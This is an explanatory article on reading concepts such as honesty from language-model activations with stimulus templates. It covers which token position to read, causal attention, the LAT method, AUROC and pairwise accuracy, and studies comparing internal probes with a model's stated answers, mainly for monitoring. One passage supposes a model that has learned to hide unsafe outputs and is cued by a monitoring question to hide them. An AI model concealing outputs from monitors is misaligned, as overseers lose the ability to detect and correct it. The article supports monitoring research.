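# Choosing the token position when reading concepts from language models with stimulus templates

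## How a template turns a concept into a vector that can be read

Reading a concept from a language model means estimating how strongly a text expresses a quality such as honesty, happiness or risk from the numbers the model computes while processing the text, not from its written answer. Researchers do this mainly to monitor models, because a model can give a wrong or insincere answer while its internal numbers still separate true statements from false ones.

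One common technique places a text, called the stimulus, inside a stimulus template, which is fixed wording that asks about the concept. The model processes the combined text, and the researcher compares one of the resulting vectors with a direction that represents the concept. The model computes a separate vector at each layer for every word or piece of a word, so even a short sentence inside a template yields about twenty vectors per layer. These vectors vary in how much information they carry about the stimulus, from a great deal to none.

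Most work of this kind goes back to linear artificial tomography (LAT), which *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced and compared to a brain scan. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) presents LAT with the same template wording and also reads the last token.

### Tokens, layers and causal attention

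A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that common words usually stay whole, while rare words break into pieces. For instance, "truthfulness" can become "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model looks up a learned vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, which appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

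Every layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from several positions. A feed-forward block then adds a further transformation that depends on that one position alone. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector x at position i after layer l is

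x(i, l) = m(i, l) + FeedForward(m(i, l)), where m(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attention(x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1)).

Each block adds to a running total, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Here, an activation is the residual stream for one token after one layer. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes activations by layer, model component and token position. Fixing the component as the residual stream leaves the researcher to choose a layer and a token position.

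*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a worked example of the attention mixture. For the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", attention at the final position puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on "please". The vector at "please" therefore contains information about the two words before it.

The attention term above includes only positions up to i, which is what "causal" attention means. A model that writes from left to right has no later tokens available when it produces the next one, so its training imposes the same limit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model sets the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of exactly zero. Models with this design are called decoders, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies it as the standard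 architecture behind GPT, Gemini and Claude.

*Sightline* (2026) points out that attention is also the only operation in such a model that moves information between positions. Some newer hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which move information between positions too. In a model that generates text, those layers also run from left to right, so the limit still holds.

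### LAT step by step

The LAT template for a decoder model reads "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following: [stimulus] The amount of [concept] is". To study honesty, the researcher fills in "honesty" as the concept and inserts stimuli that show it to different degrees, such as "She admitted the mistake to her boss." and "She hid the mistake from her boss." The model processes each filled-in template once, without having to generate any text.

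The wording matters a good deal. When Zou and colleagues also fed the model scenarios without the template, accuracy on a task about pleasant and unpleasant events dropped sharply. A 2023 post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, uses nearly the same template for happiness and calls it crucial for separating the examples.

From each run the researcher keeps one activation, h(s), at a chosen layer and token position. LAT then groups the stimuli into random pairs, typically 5 to 128 of them, and computes a normalized difference for each pair:

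D = (h(s₁) − h(s₂)) / ‖h(s₁) − h(s₂)‖

Subtraction removes whatever the two activations share, including most of the effect of the template itself. Dividing by the length gives every pair the same influence. (Zou and colleagues write only "normalize"; division by length is the usual meaning.)

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the unit vector v along which the differences D vary most, by maximizing the sum of (v·(D − D̄))² over all pairs, where D̄ is the average difference. This first principal component is the reading vector. The hope is that the stimuli differ in the target concept more consistently than in anything else.

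Suppose each activation had only two numbers, one that varies with honesty and one that varies with the topic of the sentence.

- An honest statement at (4, 1) and a dishonest one at (1, 1) differ by (3, 0), which normalizes to (1, 0).
- A dishonest statement at (0, 2) and an honest one at (3, 2) give (−1, 0).
- Two honest statements on different topics, at (4, 3) and (4, 1), give (0, 1).

These three differences vary most along the honesty axis, so v is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). PCA can return either one, because the variance is the same in both directions, so the labels determine the sign. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), which adapts Zou and colleagues' program, counts how often the labelled positive example in a group gets the highest score and how often it gets the lowest, and flips v if the lowest is more frequent.

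To score a new text, the researcher wraps it in the same template, takes h at the same layer and position, normalizes it with the values from the training data and computes v·h. Without the normalization, if v = (1, 0), a new statement with h = (2, 5) scores 2, whatever its topic.

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised, which is true of finding the direction, but choosing its sign and the layer requires labels. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, one version of their experiment used 25 labelled examples from a different question set to choose both.

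Randomizing the order within pairs matters because PCA subtracts the average difference before it looks for variation. When honest statements come first in about half the pairs, the average is close to zero, so subtracting it removes little. If the honest statement always came first, the toy differences would be (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first principal component would be an equal mixture of honesty and topic. A blog post by bamdad, *Two bugs in repeng*, documents an extreme case in a library that builds such vectors. When one fixed positive text was paired with many negative ones, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer with the main direction of variation among the negative texts alone, and it contained almost nothing of the concept. Zou and colleagues use function templates that instruct the model to behave one way or the opposite way, and they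 avoid this problem by reversing every other difference.

With random pairs, a handful of stimuli in a space of several thousand dimensions can happen to share some superficial feature, which PCA will then pick up. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average for this reason.

### The candidate positions

The procedure is the same whichever token supplies h. The honesty prompt below has numbered positions. For simplicity, each word and punctuation mark counts as one token.

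```
 1 Consider   2 the        3 amount   4 of        5 honesty   6 in    7 the    8 following   9 :
10 She       11 admitted  12 the     13 mistake  14 to       15 her  16 boss  17 .
18 The       19 amount    20 of      21 honesty  22 is
```

| Position | Token | Name | Text that its activation can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | honesty | concept-name token, opening mention | "Consider the amount of honesty" |
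| 11 | admitted | concept-bearing token | the opening line and "She admitted" |
| 17 | . | last token of the stimulus | the opening line and the whole stimulus |
| 21 | honesty | concept-name token, closing mention | the whole stimulus and "The amount of honesty" |
| 22 | is | last template token | the whole prompt |
| between 17 and 18, or after 22 | turn markers | chat delimiters | the whole stimulus, and the closing question if it comes earlier |

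Zou and colleagues use the way models learn to argue for two of these positions. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so it has to form its answer to the question about the concept at the last template token, which is the position they use by default. They also consider the word that names the concept a natural place to look, because its tokens can hold a rich representation of that concept. If the word spans several tokens, they suggest taking the most representative one or averaging them.

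Templates include chat delimiters because the input format of chat models puts special markers around each turn of a conversation. In Zou and colleagues' happiness template, the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes between the scenario and the words "The happiness of the scenario is". Their emotion template ends at that marker, so its last token is part of a chat delimiter. Results reported "at the last token" in two papers can therefore come from quite different tokens.

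Researchers usually count from the end, with −1 for the last token. The count is easy to get wrong, so printing the token list is safer than counting words. In "The happiness of the scenario is", the word "happiness" is fifth from the end, yet Zou and colleagues give its index as −6. Their indices for the pieces of "truthfulness" in their other template are off by one in the same way. An extra token after "is" would explain both. It is probably a trailing space, since *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* prints its prompt with one. If the tokenizer turns that space into a token, the space is at position −1 and "is" moves to −2.

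### Why the opening mention of the concept carries no information

In a decoder model, position 5 is useless for reading the concept, even though the word there names it, because causal attention prevents that position from using any tokens after it.

Before the first layer, the vectors at positions 1 to 5 depend only on the template's own words. Attention in the first layer mixes, for position 5, the vectors from positions 1 to 5 and no others, and the feed-forward block works on the result at position 5 alone. After one layer, then, the vectors at positions 1 to 5 are still the same for every stimulus. The second layer starts from those identical vectors, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on up the stack. For any two stimuli and at any layer,

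h₅(s₁) = h₅(s₂), and therefore h₅(s₁) − h₅(s₂) = 0.

Every difference that LAT would feed into PCA is zero, so normalizing would divide zero by zero, and PCA has no variation to find. Using a direction v from elsewhere does not help, because v·h₅ is the same for every text. The same is true at all nine tokens before the stimulus and at any opening words the stimuli share, such as "She" at position 10 in both example sentences.

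In practice, rounding errors may hide the problem. The same words can produce activations that differ in their last decimals when the program processes prompts in batches of different shapes. Normalization would scale these tiny differences up to unit length, and PCA would still return a direction. A researcher who reads position 5 by mistake may therefore get a plausible-looking vector and no error message.

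Companies that run language models rely on the fact that later text cannot alter the activations of earlier tokens. Their servers store the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins with the same tokens. vLLM's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* says that this practice adds almost no overhead and does not change the model's outputs, and it lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its users. If later text could alter the earlier activations, the reuse would corrupt the outputs.

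Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, encountered the same limit while building vectors for comparing sentences. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical activations over the first three words, which makes the sentences look more alike than they are. They therefore gave the model each sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy, where attention can reach the whole first copy. To test this, they used sentences with the same first half and different second halves, and averaged activations over only the shared half of the second copy. A sentence was usually closer to its paraphrase than to the version with a different meaning, so the repeated early words contained information about the words that followed them.

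The closing mention of "honesty" at position 21 is a repetition of this kind. It is the same word as at position 5, but it comes after the whole stimulus. The opening mention is still useful because every later token can attend to it. The activation at "admitted" may therefore differ between the templated prompt and free text, even though the surrounding sentence is the same.

None of this applies to encoder models such as BERT and DeBERTa. Their attention runs in both directions, so the vector at position 5 can include information from positions 10 to 17 from the first layer on. For encoders, Zou and colleagues drop everything after the stimulus and read the vector at the concept word in the opening line. With DeBERTa, this averaged 82% accuracy on six two-choice tasks, where a decoder read at the same position could do no better than chance.

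### The name of a concept and its expression

"Concept token" could mean either "honesty" at position 21, which is part of the template and names the concept, or "admitted" at position 11, which is part of the stimulus and expresses the concept. The literature often conflates the two. Zou and colleagues use the term for the token that names the concept.

A concept-name token is the same word in every prompt and sits at a known distance from the end, so any difference between two activations there must come from the stimuli. Concept-bearing tokens vary from text to text. The example has "admitted", the contrasting sentence has "hid", and a stimulus that only implies dishonesty may have no such token. The difference between the activations at "admitted" and "hid" also includes differences between the words that are unrelated to honesty, and the researcher has to find the right word in each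 text before reading its activation.

The sentences "She admitted nothing to her boss" and "She admitted the mistake to her boss" first differ at position 12. Because attention is causal, they produce exactly the same activation at position 11, so no reading vector can separate them there. At the closing "honesty" or at "is", the model can attend to "nothing", though it may not use the word.

### AUROC and pairwise accuracy

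Comparing positions requires a measure of how well the scores v·h separate texts with the concept from texts without it. One of two common measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the detection threshold moves. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. Position 5 in a decoder gives exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

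Pairwise accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the member with more of the concept gets the higher score. Three invented pairs, each with an honest and a dishonest version of the same situation, show how much the two measures can differ.

| Situation | Score of honest version | Score of dishonest version |
|---|---|---|
| Broken printer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Exam result | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tax return | 0.2 | 0.1 |

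The honest version scores higher in every row, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUROC compares each honest score with all three dishonest ones, which makes nine comparisons. The honest score of 0.9 is higher in three of them, 0.5 in two and 0.2 in one, so AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. AUROC is lower because the situations themselves shift the scores, and only pairwise accuracy cancels that shift. AUROC better reflects the task of a monitor that sees one text at a time, with no matched version to compare it with.

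Some datasets permit only the pairwise measure. The Utility dataset, which supplies many of the results on happiness templates, labels which of two scenarios is more pleasant but does not rate either one alone. In one pair, someone forgot to wear a mask when visiting a nursing home or, in the more pleasant version, a pet store. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* scores such a pair by projecting the standardized difference between the two activations onto the direction and checking the sign.

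The 50% pairwise accuracy expected from guessing is too low a baseline for judging a reading vector. In the same post, random directions reached about 60% in the later layers of Llama-2-7B-chat once each pointed toward higher utility. When activations differ strongly between the two classes, using labels to choose the sign of a meaningless direction is enough to raise its accuracy above chance. A pairwise accuracy of 60% at some token is therefore weak evidence that the reading vector captures the concept there.

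## Reading at the last token of the template

In the honesty prompt, the last template token is "is", at position 22. The model predicts the next word there, perhaps "high" or "low". Most researchers who use stimulus templates read the activation at this token.

### How information about the stimulus reaches the last token

To predict the next token, a decoder takes the activation h at the last position after the final layer and computes its dot product with a learned vector u(w) for each entry w in its vocabulary. Leaving out a normalization step,

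logit(w) = u(w)·h.

A higher logit makes the word more probable. The word "is" stays the same whatever the stimulus, so the model can give a higher probability to "high" after "She admitted the mistake to her boss." and to "low" after "She hid the mistake from her boss." only if h differs between the two prompts. That difference must come through attention, and training strengthens attention to whatever helps predict the answer.

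Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, tested how much this depends on the question coming last. They gave three models a question and a passage that either contained the answer (a useful passage) or did not, and trained a linear classifier on the activation of the last input token to tell the two cases apart. The classifier already found over 95% of the useful passages at around layer 13. They then moved or removed the question without retraining the classifier. The table gives the share of useful passages that scored in the top 30%, where random scoring would give about 0.30.

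| Dataset | Question after the passage | Question before the passage | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyRetrieval | 1.00 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.25 |
| NaturalQA | 0.97 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.36 |
| TriviaQA | 0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.36 |

A template would add less for a concept like honesty than the last column suggests, because a statement can be dishonest without anyone asking about it, whereas nobody can judge a passage's relevance without knowing the question. The middle column is more informative. When the question comes first, the passage's tokens can already reflect the question, yet the classifier does worse on all three datasets. Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since the classifier had trained only on prompts with the question at the end.

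Researchers who build sentence embeddings, vectors for comparing the meanings of sentences, use the same position. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) describes PromptEOL, a widely used template from 2023, `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "`. The activation at the final quotation mark serves as the embedding. The phrase "in one word" discourages the model from spreading the meaning over a long continuation, so this activation has to summarize the sentence. According to *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), PromptEOL gives usable embeddings without any training. A LAT template uses the last token in the same way, but to capture a single concept.

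The final layer is often a poor place to read such a summary, and the same overview notes that intermediate layers often beat it across 32 embedding tasks. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) attributes this to training, which shapes the final activation to distinguish the correct next word from other candidates. Two sentences with different meanings can have similar activations if they make the same continuations likely.

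### The concept or the answer

A score at the last token may therefore reflect how honest the stimulus is, or merely which word the model is about to produce. When the model answers correctly and sincerely, the two agree, and accuracy alone cannot tell them apart. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the difference between the two logits is

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (u(Yes) − u(No))·h.

This margin m is the dot product of an activation with a fixed direction, just like a LAT score. If PCA finds a reading vector close to u(Yes) − u(No), the LAT score roughly reproduces the answer the model would give if asked directly. The score then doesn't help a monitor when that answer is wrong or insincere.

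Suppose the activation had only two numbers, one for the honesty of the statement and one for how strongly the model leans toward answering "high". If the model rates every honest training statement high and every dishonest one low, their activations are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two numbers always match, so the training data can't separate them, and the reading vector is about (0.71, 0.71). Honest statements score 1.41 and dishonest ones score 0. If the model then rates a dishonest statement high while the first number stays at 0, the activation is (0, 1) and the score is 0.71, halfway between the scores for honest and dishonest statements.

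The last token also holds information about the coming answer that has little to do with the concept. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studies models that choose the better of two texts. Linear classifiers trained on activations from just before the verdict predicted whether the model would change its choice if the two texts were swapped, and classifiers trained on one benchmark worked on another without adaptation. A hint in the prompt about the expected answer can also change the last-token score.

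Some methods read one token later, after an answer word. They append "Yes" to one copy of a question such as "Is [claim] true?" and "No" to another, then compare the two activations. Most of the raw difference probably reflects which word the researcher appended, as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out, so these methods subtract the average activation for each word before making the comparison.

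### The 2023 results for LAT

Zou and colleagues supported their choice of the last token with experiments on Llama 2 models, which were current in 2023. With the happiness template, accuracy at that token was high in the middle and later layers.

Their main evidence that the question matters is that accuracy on Llama-2-13B-chat dropped when they removed the template. But removing the template both takes away the question and changes the last token from a fixed word to the end of the scenario. A neutral template such as "The length of the scenario is" would keep the last word fixed and remove only the question about happiness.

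With the template, LAT reached 81.0% accuracy for utility, 85.0% for morality, 72.5% for power, 92.6% for probability and 90.7% for risk. For probability and risk, LAT used 50 pairs to find the direction and 25 more to choose the layer, and the results are pairwise accuracies. These two figures may overstate how well the method works. GPT-3.5 wrote the events under instructions to produce, for example, one "highly likely" and one "highly unlikely" event, so many pairs probably differ by a wide margin. The templates for morality and power end in a chat delimiter rather than in "is".

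These five figures don't show whether LAT adds anything to the model's own answer. To test this, Zou and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA in which the model picks the one true answer from several. Their first baseline was the usual evaluation, which selects the answer with the highest probability as a reply to the question. They added a stronger baseline, in which the model rates the truthfulness of each answer with one of seven verbal expressions and the ratings are averaged, weighted by their probabilities. Both baselines are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no solved examples.

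| Model | Most probable answer | Verbal rating | LAT with three sets of stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

LAT scores 14 to 40 percentage points higher than choosing the most probable answer. The verbal rating is the fairer comparison because, like LAT, it uses a prompt about truthfulness. LAT beats it by 23 to 27 points for the smallest model and 7 to 11 for the largest, but for the 13B model the difference ranges from slightly negative to 4 points.

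Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and gave both methods the same number of examples. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, LAT scored higher on all five question-answering benchmarks, by 10.8 points on OpenbookQA and RACE but by only 0.8 on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, the 70B model did better with few-shot prompting, scoring 78.5% against 75.1% with LAT.

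### Prompted probing with GPT-4o

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of reading with and without a template. Its method, prompted probing, keeps LAT's idea of asking about the concept but replaces PCA with logistic regression, a supervised linear classifier. Tillman and Mossing tested it on four tasks, using activations from an earlier snapshot of GPT-4o as deployed in ChatGPT.

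| Task | Texts | Test examples (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | passages and conversations labelled by experts | 149 / 373 |
| Violence | the same collection | 222 / 300 |
| Hallucination | the model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | 1,013 / 1,017 |
| Sentiment | film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 / 835 |

The model received each text in three forms. The no-prompt form contained only the passage, in chat format. The suffix-only form added a request after the passage to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it contained a category of content, such as violence. The prefix-plus-suffix form also named the category before the passage. Both prompted forms end where the assistant's turn begins, so their last token is part of a chat delimiter.

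At the last token, classifiers with a prompt outperformed those without one, by the widest margin when labelled examples were scarce. Prompted probing was broadly the most data-efficient method in the study. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question in the prompt makes the model concentrate information about the concept at the last token. This helps most when there are few labels, because with many labels a classifier can learn to pick out weaker traces of the concept in the unprompted activation.

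The suffix-only form improved accuracy almost as much as the form with a prefix, so naming the concept in advance, as the LAT template does in its opening line, seems to add little for these tasks. Because attention is causal, a question after the passage cannot change the activations of the passage's own tokens. The information about violence or harassment must therefore have been available in those activations already, or the model must have worked it out from them while processing the suffix.

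Using only a suffix also saves a lot of computation. A monitor that checks a conversation for N categories with a prefix has to process the whole conversation N times, because each prefix changes the activations at every later token. With only suffixes, it can process the conversation once and then process the N short suffixes. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens and ten categories with 40 template tokens each, this takes about 1,400 tokens instead of 10,400. An unprompted classifier needs even less computation, because it can use the activations from the model's original run. Tillman and Mossing used the suffix-only form for their main results, although a prefix would have improved them slightly.

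They tried several ways of combining the activations of all tokens. With ordinary activations, taking the maximum over tokens worked less well than using the last token alone, and averaging unit-length activations over the passage was substantially worse. Taking the maximum did help when applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents each activation using a few features from a large dictionary (in their case, 64 out of 512,000). Given enough labels, classifiers on these pooled features matched prompted probing without asking the model a question. Combining the two methods brought no substantial further gain.

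Sentiment was an exception, as the pooled features did worse than the last token when there were few labels. Reading the features at the last token alone recovered much of the loss. Tillman and Mossing suspect that a review's final token already holds most of the signal and that the other tokens mainly add noise. The benefit of pooling thus depends on how evenly the evidence is spread across a text.

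Layers about 75% of the way through the model were roughly optimal with or without a prompt. This agrees with work on sentence embeddings, which also favors intermediate layers.

To test whether the classifiers carry over to different data, Tillman and Mossing trained them on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also trained on either single messages or multi-turn conversations and tested on the other format. (Their text and figure caption disagree on which format they trained on.) They ran both tests for two categories. In all four cases, prompted probing did as well as or better than the unprompted last token when compared at the same accuracy on data like the training data. Pooled autoencoder features sometimes did worse than the unprompted last token, most clearly when the language changed.

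For conversations, the prompted classifiers rewrite the chat as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant", while the unprompted classifier keeps the chat markers. This formatting change may account for some of the difference between their results. The study also covers only one model, and the authors mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best method on the moderation tasks.

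### Asking the model directly

The zero-shot baseline in the same study needs no classifier. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o the question and computed the AUROC of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. This baseline was strong, but with enough labelled data all their supervised methods could beat it, and on hallucination they did so by a wide margin.

The hallucination result needs careful interpretation. For each question, the model produced five answers, and Tillman and Mossing kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore has the same label, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which questions GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without judging the answer. Keeping the training and test questions separate does not prevent this, because hard questions may resemble one another.

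Tillman and Mossing reproduced LAT with the prefix-plus-suffix prompt, last-token activations and differences between all pairs of training examples. It never outperformed the margin. When labels were scarce, it did about as well as prompted probing on some tasks, but its performance levelled off below that of the model's own answer. Using labels to pair positive with negative examples before running PCA helped little or not at all.

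This contradicts the conclusion that Zou and colleagues drew in 2023. Tillman and Mossing propose that GPT-4o is more capable than the Llama 2 models, so a reading vector has less to add to its answers. The older results partly support this, since LAT's lead on TruthfulQA was by far the largest for the smallest model. The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because LAT had no consistent advantage on the utility scenarios even in 2023. The verbal rating scored 80.3%, 78.7% and 83.9% there for the three sizes of Llama 2, against 79.2%, 80.4% and 79.4% for LAT at the last token.

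The prompt may also matter. Tillman and Mossing told the model to reply "Yes" or "No", so the coming answer was probably one of the main things that varied at the last token. PCA without labels finds the directions of greatest variation. In that case, LAT would approximate the margin from a limited sample, and we would have no reason to expect it to outperform the margin itself.

A second classifier trained on both the prompted probe's score and the margin did not substantially outperform the better of the two alone. The probe and the answer therefore do not seem to contain complementary information that a simple combination could capture.

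Their baseline could probably be stronger, because they put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason before answering. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tried three prompt templates on 16 models and found that minimal changes could skew zero-shot performance. Adding up to 32 solved examples did not help GPT-4o, and it tended to hurt performance on harassment and violence, perhaps because those examples are often hundreds of tokens long.

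If a model has learned to conceal unsafe outputs, a monitoring question could also cue it to conceal them, a risk that unprompted reading avoids. If that happened, prompted probing would fail along with the model's stated answer. Tillman and Mossing see no sign of this in their hallucination results, but they had no model with a strong incentive to deceive.

### When activations reveal more than the answer

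Later studies separately measure the word the model produces, its margin over the alternatives, and the information a classifier can find in the activations, which earlier comparisons often mixed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured all three on a logic task in which the model had to output whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit made each of the others invalid. The classifier was always tested on forms of argument that were absent from its training data.

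| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer, accuracy | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Yes–no margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Classifier on activations, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin with an adjusted threshold, accuracy | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

The smallest model answered "YES" every time, so its replies showed no ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet its margin for "YES" over "NO" was usually higher for the valid ones. All the margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The 8B model gave 113 replies that contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

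For the two larger models, the classifier read the last input token and gained only about 0.01 in AUROC over the margin. (For the smallest, it read the answer token itself.) On this task, nearly everything a linear classifier could find at the last token was also present in the coming answer. AUROC ignores the threshold, so the baseline that Tillman and Mossing used avoids the smallest model's failure. A study that compares a probe with the model's written answers doesn't avoid that failure, and may attribute to the probe knowledge that the logits also contain.

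The same experiments show that a model can distinguish valid from invalid conclusions and still give the wrong answer. When Villuri and colleagues replaced the words with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of the 4B model's margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. A value so far below 0.5 means that the model had separated the two kinds of conclusion but attached the wrong letters to them. A reading vector aligned with the letters would have scored invalid conclusions above valid ones almost every time.

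The gap between what a model answers and what its activations show is larger on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether an answer is true, with a supervised score based on average activations. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, and the activation score reached 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the activation score was 0.93. TruthfulQA asks about popular errors that models confidently repeat, so the 2023 result that made LAT look best came from the kind of data where a model's answer is least informative.

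Obscure facts may be another such case. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rank up to 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They counted how often a correct answer scored above a wrong one for the same question, so a classifier could not succeed by spotting hard questions. A linear classifier on the activations beat P(True) and every other score based on the model's output, by 57% in relative terms for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. When the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave both the correct "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group" a P(True) of 0.98, whereas the classifier ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The prompt for P(True) used the letters "A" and "B" for correct and incorrect, so labels like those that misled Qwen3-4B may explain some of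 the gap.

Gekhman and colleagues' classifier performed similarly with and without a request to verify the answer, which is the clearest exception to the finding that a template helps. They had 2,000 labelled examples, and each text already contained a question and a proposed answer, so the model was likely to represent correctness even without the request.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that models' activations outperform their answers by the most when surface features mislead the models. On a benchmark where the more appealing of two replies is the worse one, the stated choices of 50 models agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while a classifier on the activations reached 84.6%. Always picking the shorter reply scores 79.9% on this benchmark, so the classifier could have learned little more than length. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence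 of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. The activations gave no advantage on two tasks where the model graded one reply at a time and so could not favour one reply over another for its position or length.

Reading an earlier layer may not avoid the model's coming answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to try it, since it locates a compact evaluation mechanism in the middle-to-late layers, separate from the later steps that turn its result into an output token. But Mukherjee and Sitaram found that copying activations from one run of a model into another could already change the verdict at a median of 58% of the model's depth, while the verdict became readable in the model's own vocabulary only at about 91%. If GPT-4o behaves similarly, the 75% depth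 that worked best for Tillman and Mossing lies between these two points, where the activations can already determine the answer although it cannot yet be read from the logits.

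## Reading at the word that names the concept

Reading at an earlier token is another way to avoid picking up the answer the model is about to give. The last mention of the concept comes one token before "is" in the honesty prompt and four tokens before "is" in the happiness template. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that reading at such a word was usually a little less accurate than reading at the last token, but much more robust when the prompt contained a misleading opinion. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, and the results had some clear exceptions.

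### What the closing mention can hold

Attention can bring information about the stimulus to the closing "honesty" just as it can to "is", but the model has to predict different words at the two positions. After "The amount of honesty", the next word is "is" whether the statement is honest or not, so a difference between two activations at "honesty" is unlikely to reflect a coming "high" or "low".

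*Contrastive Projection* (2026) illustrates this with the small model Phi-2. The method subtracts the activations of two prompts at the same position and lists the vocabulary words that the difference favours. The prompts here are "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is". At "Japan", the difference reflects whether the model has to apply the capital or the currency relation. One token later, at "is", it reflects the answers, with "Tokyo, London, Paris" in one direction and "yen, dollar, yuan" in the other.

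However, the model does not have to gather information about honesty at the word "honesty". It has to produce an answer only at "is", where attention can reach the stimulus directly. The concept-name token will hold useful information only if training has led the model to compute part of the answer there.

The choice of layer also matters more at this position. The activation at "honesty" after a given layer can influence "is" only through the attention blocks of later layers. After the final layer, no attention blocks remain, so the activation is used only to predict the next word. We should therefore expect information about the stimulus to be easiest to find in the middle layers. Zou and colleagues' plot of accuracy by layer on the Utility pairs fits this. Accuracy was high in the middle layers at both "happiness" and the last token, but it stayed high in the later layers only at the last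 token. A researcher who chooses a late layer because it works at the last token may get a poor result at the concept word.

Zou and colleagues suggest this position because the word's tokens can represent the concept richly. But the word has the same meaning in every prompt, so LAT's subtraction removes that meaning and the reading vector can capture only what varies with the stimulus.

The name of a concept and its expression in a text seem to be related inside the model. Zou and colleagues built a utility direction from words alone, by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". It separated pleasant from unpleasant scenarios well. But removing that direction from the activations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the model must also represent utility in other directions.

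### Words split into several tokens

When the concept word spans several tokens, the researcher has to choose one token or use the mean of them all. Zou and colleagues give "truth" as an example of the most representative token in "truthfulness".

Research on how models assemble words supports reading at the last piece instead. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) uses the example of "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention brings information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness", and the feed-forward blocks then retrieve a representation of the whole word. In most cases the last piece could be decoded as the full word after three to five layers, but this never worked for 23% of multi-token words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent word forms, reads the last piece for this reason. Reading at the first piece misses the rest of the word,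 since "truth" cannot attend to the "ful" and "ness" that follow it. This is less of a problem in a LAT template, because "truth" can attend to the complete word in the opening line.

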